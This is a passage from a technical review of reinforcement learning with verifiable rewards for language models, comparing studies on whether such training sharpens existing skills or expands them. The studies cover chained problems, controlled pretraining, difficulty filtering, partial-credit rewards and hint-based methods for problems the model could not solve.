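Multiplying the success rates of Qu's models on F and G predicts almost perfect performance on mixed problems, but all three models scored zero before receiving mixed examples. The string model trained on single functions failed for a similar reason, since it often ignored all but one function. Improving the individual operations cannot help much when the main problem is connecting them.

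Later steps can also be harder than earlier ones. After training on pairs, the string model solved 64% of pairs, which would correspond to 80% accuracy per function if the functions were equally difficult and errors were independent. At that accuracy, it would have solved 51% of three-function chains, but it solved 27%. Some functions lengthen the string, for instance by doubling every character, so the next function gets a longer input than the model usually saw when it learned the functions separately.

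The formula can also underestimate the pass rate. Suppose a model uses a good method in half of its attempts, with 90% accuracy per step, and a poor method in the other half, with 50% accuracy. Its average accuracy per step is 70%, which gives a predicted pass rate of 0.03 for ten steps. The actual pass rate is about 0.17, because nearly all the successes come from attempts with the good method. A model that corrects its mistakes can also exceed the predicted pass rate.

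The researchers found correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between the product of the step success rates and success on the full problem. These correlations support the view that the quality of the steps matters, but they don't show that the two quantities are equal. If a model always solved full problems half as often as this product predicted, the correlation would still be perfect.

The type of task probably explains why single-step training worked here but largely failed in the experiments with string functions and data structures. Each problem in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* repeated one kind of operation, and the expression showed which elements to combine. A model that could already evaluate an expression in order mainly needed to make fewer mistakes. Models that ignored nested functions or had trouble switching between skills also needed practice with combined problems.

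### Chained mathematics problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary mathematics problems by making one depend on the answer to another. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum, X, of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 5 and 2, so X is 7. The combined problem then defines Y as X − 6, which is 1, and replaces a 1 in the second problem with Y. The model must solve the first problem to get the number it needs for the second, and the checker checks only the second answer.

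They trained four Qwen3 base models on problems from MATH or on chains of two such problems. The table compares the models' average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, using 12,000 training problems in each case, and their accuracy on chains of three problems, which were longer than any chain used in training.

| Starting model | Benchmarks, ordinary training | Benchmarks, chained training | Three-problem chains, ordinary training | Three-problem chains, chained training |
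|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16.6% | 18.8% | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 21.6% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 25.7% | 30.4% | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 15.5% | 30.1% | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The large improvement on three-problem chains resembles the string model's progress from pairs to longer chains. The gains on ordinary benchmarks are smaller, except for the 30B model. After ordinary training, that model scored lower than the 8B model, so its large gain may reflect an unusually poor baseline and is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that chaining helps larger models more.

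Two controls on the 4B model tested whether the connection between problems mattered. Across six benchmarks, including two outside mathematics, the model averaged 28.1% after ordinary training and 30.3% after chained training. It averaged 24.8% when trained on two unconnected problems placed side by side, and 28.0% when the problems were connected but the answer to the first was supplied. The benefit therefore seems to require the model to work out the intermediate answer and use it, although a difference of about two points between single runs is modest.

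The model rarely skipped the intended steps by guessing. It gave the correct final answer after finding the wrong intermediate value in only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues examined. Chaining can also make use of problems that have become too easy to provide a training signal, because a chain is harder than its parts.

Xu and colleagues also trained the 4B model in stages, first on ordinary problems, then on chains of two, and finally on chains of three. Its average across six benchmarks rose from 28.1% to 34.4% and then 36.4%. But training on chains of three from the start gave 29.8%, slightly less than training on chains of two, so longer chains alone do not explain the gains from the staged run, which also gave the model more training.

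These scores measure accuracy per attempt, so they do not show whether training on chained problems let the models solve problems they couldn't solve before. The models trained on ordinary problems already solved 40% to 70% of the three-problem chains per attempt, so the improvement on most of these chains is probably sharpening.

### From invented operations to mathematics and code

The string and digit experiments show that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities by combining skills it already has, which refutes the claim that it never does. They do not show how often this happens in mathematics or programming, where models have already seen many combinations during pretraining. Experiments that control the pretraining data can address that question more directly.

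Model size is one reason to be cautious about generalizing these results. The models in Qu's experiment have fewer than two billion parameters, and the model in the string experiment has eight billion. Larger models may produce complete solutions more often, which would help reinforcement learning get started, but they may also leave fewer simple combinations for it to discover.

A more important difference is that the prompts for string functions and digit operations specify which operations to use and in what order. In a difficult mathematics problem, finding the right sequence is often the main task. Countdown is somewhat closer to such problems because the model has to choose the operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning on Countdown helped models solve larger puzzles and use arrangements of operations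 absent from training. The models learned expressions with the calculation balanced between two halves sooner than deeply nested ones, and they continued to struggle when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side. Since a model writes from left to right, such expressions may require it to plan the later calculation before writing the beginning.

Results on writing programs are less encouraging. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on building programs from known operations. A few supervised examples that did not allow shortcuts taught the models to combine operations, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. The contrast with string functions suggests that following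 a longer sequence may be easier to learn than discovering one, though the tasks differ in other ways.

He and colleagues tried a more practical task in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct turned requests into calls to software functions. Training on requests that needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. But the calls ran in parallel, so none needed the result of another. The experiment is therefore more a test of handling several tasks in one request than of building a chain of dependent steps.

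Chained mathematics problems would allow a stronger test. Researchers could select chains that a model never solves in 256 attempts, even though it reliably solves each part, and count how many it solves in 256 attempts after training. Checking the intermediate answers would exclude most lucky successes. Comparing training on the parts with training on shorter chains would show whether the model needed more accurate steps or practice in connecting them.

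## Experiments that control what the model learned before reinforcement learning

Most mathematics experiments so far used released models such as Qwen, whose developers have not published all the training data. To learn how earlier training affects RLVR, some researchers train small models from scratch on known data, or alter an existing model in a known way, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to each version. Any differences in the results beyond chance must then come from differences between the models before reinforcement learning.

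### Problems slightly longer than those in pre-training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, a city has three high schools, the same number of elementary schools and two medical schools, and the total of eight determines how many medical schools another city has. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about zoo animals or a film festival.

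The number of arithmetic operations in a problem sets its difficulty. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In testing, they accepted a solution only if every step and the final answer were correct, which excludes nearly all lucky answers.

The training reward rose substantially on problems in the 9–12 and 11–14 operation ranges but stalled in the 7–10 and 17–20 ranges. Training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The base model almost never solved these longer problems in 128 attempts, and neither stage of training included problems that long. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points, so training clearly expanded what the model could solve in 128 attempts.

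On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both sides of the debate are right, but about different problems. They argue that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems that pre-training covered well and extends its abilities on problems at its "edge of competence".

The part of this conclusion about sharpening follows almost automatically from the experiment's design, because the base model's pass@128 on the shorter problems was already close to 100% and could hardly rise. On AIME 2024, by contrast, Yue and colleagues' 7B base model left 7 of 30 problems unsolved after 1,024 attempts, and the model trained with RLVR solved none of those 7 either. Heavy coverage in pre-training may explain that result, but an experiment whose base model already scored near the maximum cannot confirm this explanation.

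The expansion could come from fewer errors per step, which would make longer chains solvable, or from better planning of long chains. The task is also unusually favourable, because pre-training consisted of worked solutions in the step-by-step format that the test required.

### The edge of competence as a pass rate

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to train on problems that the model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k. For their own model, they describe the edge as the range where pass@128 is above zero. The table translates this into pass rates and shows how often a group of six rollouts, the size they report, would contain both successes and failures, and how often an offline 20–80% filter with 16 rollouts would keep the problem.

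| Pass rate | pass@128 | Mixed groups of 6 | Kept by a 20–80% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.47 | 3% | Almost never |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 47% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 74% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 97% | 98% |

Much of the edge therefore lies below the usual band. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 fits the advice, since the model usually fails it on a single attempt but nearly always solves it within 128 attempts. The filter would still discard it more than 99% of the time.

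The comparison is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues chose training problems by number of operations, not by pass rate, so the 11–14 range probably mixed problems inside the band with problems far below it. Their strict scoring also makes the problems look harder than they were during GRPO training, which in these runs rewarded only the final answer. When they also rewarded correct steps, pass@1 on the longest problems rose by another 4 to 5 points. They did not compare their recommended filter with a 20–80% band.

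They also suggest remeasuring the edge as the model improves, so that problems once out of reach enter the training set. This would create a self-paced curriculum, similar to an online difficulty band with a much lower floor.

### How much earlier exposure is enough

In a second experiment, the pre-training data included zoo problems of every length but only two-operation problems about schools. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of these school problems, then ran the same GRPO training on an equal mix of zoo and school problems.

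With a share of 0% or 0.1%, the model did not learn to solve longer school problems through RLVR. With 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The model already knew how to carry out long calculations and seems to have needed only enough familiarity with the new setting to use that skill there. The 1% share is still about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens.

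The kind of exposure mattered as well as the amount. When 0.1% of the pre-training data consisted of school problems of every length, the ability transferred substantially even when RLVR used only zoo problems. A model that has never read about schools may fail because it doesn't know the vocabulary, so the 0% result is weak evidence that it lacked a reasoning skill.

A third experiment varied how many of the harder problems, with about 8 to 10 operations, the model saw in pre-training. Models that saw more of them always did better, both before and after RLVR. RLVR produced its largest gain, 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, when the harder problems made up 20% of the pre-training data. The gain was smaller when pre-training included more of them. A large gain from RLVR can therefore reflect a weak starting point, and the best final model may not be the one that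 improved most.

### Moving compute to mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model still learns to predict text, but from data closer to the target task. Zhang and colleagues used worked solutions, 80% of them with 11 to 14 operations, and ran GRPO on the same mixture of problems. They estimated the compute for both stages in tokens so that they could divide a fixed total between them. For example, 2.1 billion tokens is enough for 4,000 mid-training updates or 100 GRPO updates.

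For problems with 11 to 14 operations, using 80% of the budget for mid-training and 20% for RLVR gave the best pass@1. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split was best, and combining the stages beat RLVR alone by 10.8%.

Mid-training made the model more reliable for the same compute, but with enough compute, RLVR alone made more of the longest problems solvable. At 4.2 billion tokens, the split with 80% RLVR still had the highest pass@128 on these problems. RLVR alone did better from 8.4 billion tokens upward. RLVR alone may not have this advantage on tasks where the starting model gets no reward at all.

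Evidence from practical tasks is still limited. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mid-training recipe for software agents and compares models with and without it, using the same 20-step GRPO run for both. The mid-trained model kept a lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, pass@8 fell from 46.1% to 39.3% for the model without mid-training, a loss of six tasks, but stayed between 45% and 46% for the mid-trained model. The developers used one seed and state that such a short run cannot show whether mid-training increases the gains from reinforcement learning.

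### One style out of several

Controlled pre-training can also show which of a model's existing habits RLVR strengthens. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems solved in code, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solved in a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solved in ordinary language. Each collection has a distinct format, so the researchers could trace every answer to the collection it resembled. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K problems.

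The small model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end. When the penalty for drifting from the base model was ten times as strong, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, pass@64 stayed stable, and pass@1 was about the same.

RLVR did not always favor the format that was most common or most accurate at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but converged on TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the model converged on that dataset's format instead, although TinyGSM's was again more accurate at the start. The model's overall accuracy then fell. The billion-parameter model moved toward answering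 in ordinary language, although this was its rarest format and TinyGSM's was initially more accurate.

These runs resemble the Qwen2.5-Math case, in which the model stopped solving some Minerva problems after training moved it from code to ordinary language. In these runs, however, the researchers know where each style came from. A change in accuracy may therefore reflect a change of style as well as better reasoning, and pass@k can fall because the model has stopped using a style that worked for some problems.

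Style does not account for everything, though, because the billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500 after training only on the easier GSM8K problems. A model pre-trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 went from 33.4% to 43.6%, and a model whose only worked solutions came from TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%. On AIME 2022–2024, pass@1 barely changed but pass@64 improved.

The design gives RLVR little opportunity to produce anything new. TinyGSM and both OpenMathInstruct collections include problems derived from the GSM8K training set, so the models had already been trained on problems closely related to those used in RLVR.

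### Habits that help a model search

Two models with similar accuracy can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with 250 steps of PPO. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen's answers showed four habits more often than Llama's did: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backward from the target. To test whether these habits caused the gap between the models after training, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. After the same PPO training, Llama's performance matched or exceeded Qwen's.

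Two controls help explain why. Llama scored 30% to 35%, no better than before, after fine-tuning on empty reasoning or on placeholder text of the same length, so longer answers alone were not enough. Fine-tuning on solutions that had the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. Llama had therefore not simply copied the right answers from a stronger model.

A model that checks and backtracks can try several combinations within one response. If each combination has a 5% chance of being right, a response that tries one succeeds 5% of the time, and a response that tries 20 succeeds 64% of the time. But 20 separate responses with one try each would also have a 64% chance of producing a right answer. Better search within a response can therefore raise pass@1 without solving any problem that repeated sampling would have missed. Gandhi and colleagues measured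 only accuracy per response, so their results do not show whether the habits led to expansion.

Because the fine-tuning examples were all Countdown puzzles, the researchers also tried more general data. They selected one set of web documents about mathematics that was rich in the habits and another that had almost none. A larger model rewrote both sets in the same format, and Llama was trained further on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other before PPO. Llama matched Qwen with the habit-rich set but improved little with the other. The habits may not be the only difference between the sets, because documents in which an author checks and revises may also explain the mathematics more carefully. The test task was again Countdown, where trying many combinations works unusually well.

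### Reinforcement learning partway through pre-training

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before RLVR. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this stage changes what RLVR does. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They tried three kinds of training on each copy: GRPO alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO on the same questions.

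After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@8 and pass@32. In the standard sequence, supervised training greatly increased pass@32, and GRPO then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RLVR itself expands what a model can do, and that the supervised stage before it causes sharpening.

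From about 10 billion tokens of pre-training onward, direct GRPO roughly matched the standard sequence on pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32. Pass@32 rose during direct GRPO because the model started lower, without the gain that supervised training had already produced in the standard sequence. RLVR can therefore replace supervised training on these problems, but the final scores give no sign that it extends the model's abilities any further.

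The largest budget, 32 attempts, is also too small to support a strong claim about expansion, since a model with a pass rate of 0.01 on a problem will usually fail all 32. Other details favour the trained models. For the earliest copies, the researchers report the random seeds that worked. With an unfavourable seed at 4 billion tokens, pass@1 barely improved and pass@32 fell, although the training reward looked nearly identical. The base models had eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models had none, so part of the change may come from learning the answer format, which earned a small reward of its own.

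On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO still scored lower than the standard sequence. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller one but gained no more from GRPO. Adding 10 billion mathematics-heavy tokens to the small model's pre-training increased the gain substantially. Because this added both more data and more relevant data, it doesn't isolate the effect of relevance. The result is still consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that modest exposure to a skill can determine whether RLVR succeeds.

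Two released models contradict the idea that RLVR only sharpens after supervised training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) started from a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On LiveCodeBench, it led its starting model by about 10% at every k up to 1,024, but in Yang's test on competition mathematics it had no clear lead at 128 attempts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) started from a stronger supervised model. Its lead over that model on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3% at k = 8 to 1.2% at k = 128, but was still 5% at k = 128 on the newest LiveCodeBench problems. The developers attribute the shrinking lead on AIME to the test's small range of possible answers, which makes guessing easier. Bansal and colleagues used the same questions in both stages, so their supervised training may have left unusually little for RLVR to add.

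Bansal and colleagues also trained a 1B model on problems it had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, a pass rate below the usual 20% cutoff. Groups of 5 rollouts reached about the same final accuracy as groups of 64, with less compute. At a pass rate of 0.05, one group of 64 almost always yields a usable update, but the same number of rollouts can fill about 13 groups of 5, and about 3 of those will be mixed. Spreading rollouts over more problems can therefore work better than concentrating them on a few, at least until pass rates are so low that small groups almost never contain a correct answer.

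### Planning and execution

A problem can be hard because the model doesn't know what to do or because it makes mistakes while doing it. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH with GRPO and sampled 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each solution contained all the essential steps (planning) and, if so, whether the Qwen model carried them out correctly (execution).

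Even the smallest model planned most problems correctly. Execution depended much more on model size than planning did. GRPO improved execution at every size and had a smaller effect on planning. In the 1.5B model, GRPO reduced elementary mathematical errors and basic logical errors, but not errors in high-school mathematics.

The improvement was also concentrated on problems of medium difficulty. On training problems, the 1.5B model's largest gain was 45 points, for problems it had initially solved 40% of the time. On test problems, its largest gain was about 35 points, at an initial pass rate of 60%. GRPO solved only two previously unsolved problems in the training sample and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this a "coverage wall". They used each model's best sampling temperature, so a poor choice of temperature does not explain the result.

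However, MATH-500 is poorly suited to testing whether fewer execution errors make unsolved problems solvable. This happens mainly when solutions are long, as in the earlier example with 20 or 30 steps, but MATH-500 solutions average only three or four. The planning scores also started high, which left little room for improvement, and the judge compared each solution with a single reference plan.

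To vary the earlier training, Qin and colleagues built an artificial task. A small model had to infer a sequence of hidden actions from a prompt and apply them to a starting state. Its pre-training data included misleading cues that usually, but not always, indicated the right action. GRPO increased pass@128 only slightly. The increase was larger when they removed the misleading cues, reduced the number of possible actions or supplied four times as much RLVR data. The wall therefore depends on the data in both stages, although the researchers warn that random search is much more effective in so small a task than in real mathematics.

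### Predicting the result from the starting model

Developers often start RLVR from the supervised model with the highest accuracy. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the worked solutions used in supervised training and the number of passes through them, then applied GRPO and measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

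For one set of Llama3-8B models, accuracy before GRPO explained 43% of the variation in accuracy afterward. This is a moderate relationship, and relying on it led to some bad choices:

- Eight passes through the same solutions gave higher accuracy before GRPO than two passes, but lower accuracy after it.
- Training on the shortest solutions raised accuracy quickly, but the final result was worse than with randomly chosen solutions.
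- Supervised training greatly improved Qwen3-4B at first, yet repeating it lowered the model's accuracy after GRPO.

Prediction error on unseen worked solutions and pass@k at a large k both predicted the outcome better than accuracy alone. The prediction error rises when a model begins to memorise its training data. At best, these measures increased the share of variation explained by 0.5 and improved the predicted ranking of the models by a similar amount. Kang and colleagues advise rejecting a starting model that has both lower accuracy and higher prediction error than another.

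Bansal and colleagues likewise found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before GRPO generally had higher pass@k afterward. Both results fit the theory of coverage and agree with Qu's digit experiment, in which a few full solutions before training seemed to determine whether GRPO could begin.

A good forecast of average accuracy is compatible with either view of RLVR. Kang and colleagues predict pass@1, which rises when rare successes become frequent, and a high pass@k before RLVR means that the model has many rare successes to make frequent. Neither study tried to predict expansion, which would require forecasting which of the problems with no success at a large k become solvable.

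## Attempts to make unsolved problems learnable

A difficulty band removes every problem the model never solves, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that are all wrong. Some of these problems become solvable anyway while the model trains on others. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) measured how many. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems (about 7%). They trained it on all 2,000 with GRPO for 1,200 updates and tested it during training with eight attempts at each of the 147. The share it solved rose from about 2% to 24% within 400 updates, then levelled off.

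Each update used 128 problems, so the run sampled every problem about 610 times. At the end, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three-quarters of the 147 problems. Researchers have tried to get a training signal from such problems using varying amounts of outside information, from none to a stronger model's complete solutions.

### Grading the failed attempts

The least demanding approach uses only the failed attempts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token, and compared failed attempts at problems it solved soon afterward with failed attempts at problems that stayed unsolved. In the attempts at problems it soon solved, more of this uncertainty was in the first fifth of the response.

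The pattern is a weak predictor. In a similar test on programming problems, a problem the model would soon solve scored higher than one that stayed unsolved in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Many first successes may also be luck. In one set of mathematics runs, with 64 attempts per problem, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. Early uncertainty may therefore identify problems with a low but steady pass rate rather than problems the model is about to learn.

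Their method, NAPO, gives negative advantages to groups in which every attempt is wrong. The attempt with the most early uncertainty gets about −1, the one with the least gets 0, and the others fall in between. They reason that an update can redirect the model more easily where it was undecided. The table shows pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
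| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

NAPO solved three more problems than GRPO on one AIME exam and two more on the other. On Math-Beyond, a benchmark designed to test whether training expands a model's reasoning abilities, the base model outperformed both trained models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO beat GRPO on AIME 2024 but solved two fewer problems on AIME 2025.

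Penalising every failure equally worked much worse. On AIME 2024, pass@256 was 17.5 points lower than NAPO's with a uniform penalty of 0.1 and 30 points lower with a uniform penalty of 1. The benefit therefore does not come from penalties alone, which fits the earlier warning that they can strengthen another wrong answer. But neither uniform penalty matched NAPO's average penalty, and Zhu and colleagues did not test assigning the same graded penalties at random, so the benefit may not come from basing the penalties on early uncertainty.

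### Adding easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In a small example, the path from node 4 to node 7 is 4, 2, 7. The hard version has ten branches, each ten nodes long. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path in it, and four training methods left it at zero:

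- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, had no successes to compare with the failures.
- VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success. To estimate that chance, it has the model finish the solution several times from before and after the step. None of these continuations succeeded, so every step scored zero.
- Progress rewards use a second model to finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helpers that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs, and about half of the steps or more then received a non-zero score. The model in training still failed and often repeated the same characters until it ran out of space.
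- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards a model for succeeding at least once in several attempts. With almost no successes, it mainly penalised failures, so strongly that the output again collapsed into repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. The more elaborate methods can make better use of successes, but they don't work without any.

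Changing the algorithm had not worked, but plain Dr. GRPO could learn the hard version when Prakash and Buvanesh filled half of the training set with easier graphs. This worked only with the right kind of easier graph.

| Easier graphs added | What happened on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | The model learned to solve about 85% |
| Two branches of five nodes | No success; the model often tried two branches and then gave up |
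| Five branches of two nodes | No success; the model looked up a connection and never learned to backtrack |
| All three kinds | The model learned to solve them |

The hard graphs require following a branch to its end, returning to the centre and trying another. Only the five-by-five graphs gave practice in all three steps. Including every available difficulty also worked, which is useful because people may not know in advance which easier problems teach the missing skill.

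A model trained on the five-by-five graphs alone solved about 65% of the hard ones. Training on the easier problems therefore produced most of the improvement, and training on the hard problems added roughly 20 points once the model could sometimes solve them. Nobody supplied a solution or a hint, so the gains came from reinforcement learning and the choice of problems. However, the evidence covers only one puzzle and one small model.

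Filtering offline for problems with a 20–80% pass rate might have prevented this success by removing the easier graphs as well. The model's pass rate started at only about 20% on the three-by-three graphs, so it was probably lower on the five-by-five graphs.

### Partial credit for tests passed

Programming offers another source of signal, because a program that fails some tests may pass others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this signal in *RL Grokking Recipe* to train a model on a task it could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They also invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining. One kind of instruction removes the first colour from the tape and uses it to choose the next step. Another adds a colour to the end. In one family of problems,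 HAS, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, so its average pass rate was below about 0.02% at 95% confidence. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS problems in two stages.

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests a program passed. The average reward rose and then levelled off, while fewer than 1% of programs passed every test.
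2. They then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

After training, the model could solve the whole test set, a clear case of expansion at 128 attempts. Both stages were necessary. Partial credit got learning started, and ordinary RLVR then led to complete solutions, with no teacher. Rewarding only complete solutions from the start achieved nothing, and giving partial credit throughout did not lead to complete solutions. Partial credit may have stopped helping because a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

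Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for a network that suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. But steady reinforcement of rare successes would look much the same as a long search followed by a sudden discovery. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in about half of the steps. In the earlier simplified analysis, a pass rate p changes at a speed proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so going from 0.1% to 1% takes about seven times as many updates as going from 1% to 90%.

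Partial credit did not work on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria problems. The share of tests passed rose a little, but no program passed them all. On HAS, easier problems could also replace partial credit, with the same restriction as in the graph puzzle. After some basic exercises, training on problems about recognising colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but training on problems that treat the tape as a binary number, which were about as difficult, did not.

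The HAS test used new colour sequences, so the learned procedure worked beyond the training problems. Sun and colleagues studied wider transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. The model could already solve some of these problems, so they rewarded only programs that passed every test.

| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
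| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| New combinations of trained features | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near 0 |

Success on new combinations rose from near zero, which agrees with the string-function experiments. But the model started with some successes, so the results do not show how far a procedure learned without any initial successes would transfer to other tasks.

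### Suggesting a strategy

Most mathematics problems offer no partial credit, but a hint can direct the model toward solutions it rarely tries. If a hint raises the chance of a correct attempt from 0.001 to 0.05, the expected number of attempts needed for a success falls from 1,000 to 20. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, had GPT-4o-mini write two short hints per problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem". The hints could be wrong, since GPT-4o-mini did not have to solve the problem and nobody checked them.

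In NudgeRL, about half of the training attempts included a suggestion, and an extra term in the objective taught the model to produce the successful solutions without one. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, NudgeRL reached an average accuracy of 48.9% on five benchmarks with eight rollouts per problem. GRPO reached 45.4% with eight rollouts and 48.7% with 32. NudgeRL needed about 44% more computation than GRPO with eight rollouts, but about a third as much as GRPO with 32.

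Randomly chosen hints worked better than the highest-ranked ones, which suggests that variety matters more than the quality of any one hint. In one example, the decisive approach used the shoelace formula, which gives the area of a polygon from its corners. The method made this approach much more common, whereas GRPO had sampled it only once.

The main evidence is about efficiency, not whether training expands what the model can solve. Lee and colleagues trained on a general problem set rather than on problems the model never solved. NudgeRL beat GRPO with eight rollouts at every k they tested, but this does not show that a model trained with NudgeRL solves more problems than the base model.

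### Revealing part of a solution

A partial solution can turn an unsolved problem into several easier ones. Zhu and Han had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, write step-by-step solutions to the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed. They then gave Qwen the first part of each solution and counted how many problems it solved within eight attempts.

| Share of the solution revealed | Problems solved within eight attempts |
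|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Revealing a quarter of the solution was enough for many of the problems to produce both correct and incorrect attempts, which gives GRPO a signal. But a model that learns to continue someone else's solution may still be unable to start its own. Zhu and Han's training method withdraws the hints gradually. Each time a problem comes up, it reveals a random number of solution steps, up to a current maximum. When it reveals fewer steps than the maximum and at least half of the attempts succeed, that smaller number becomes the new maximum. The maximum never rises after failures, so practice shifts toward solving the problem unaided.

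They discarded the problems that DeepSeek got wrong and, of the rest, kept the 128 with the shortest text. The table compares training on these 128 with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems, using the same number of updates. Scores are single-attempt accuracy in percent. Qwen3-1.7B had failed each of the 22 new problems 64 times.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO, 2,000 problems | Hints, 128 unsolved problems |
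|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, nine benchmarks | 36.8 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, nine benchmarks | 22.9 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 22 new unsolved problems | 0.6 | 23.9 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 22 new unsolved problems | 0.0 | 16.5 | 23.3 |

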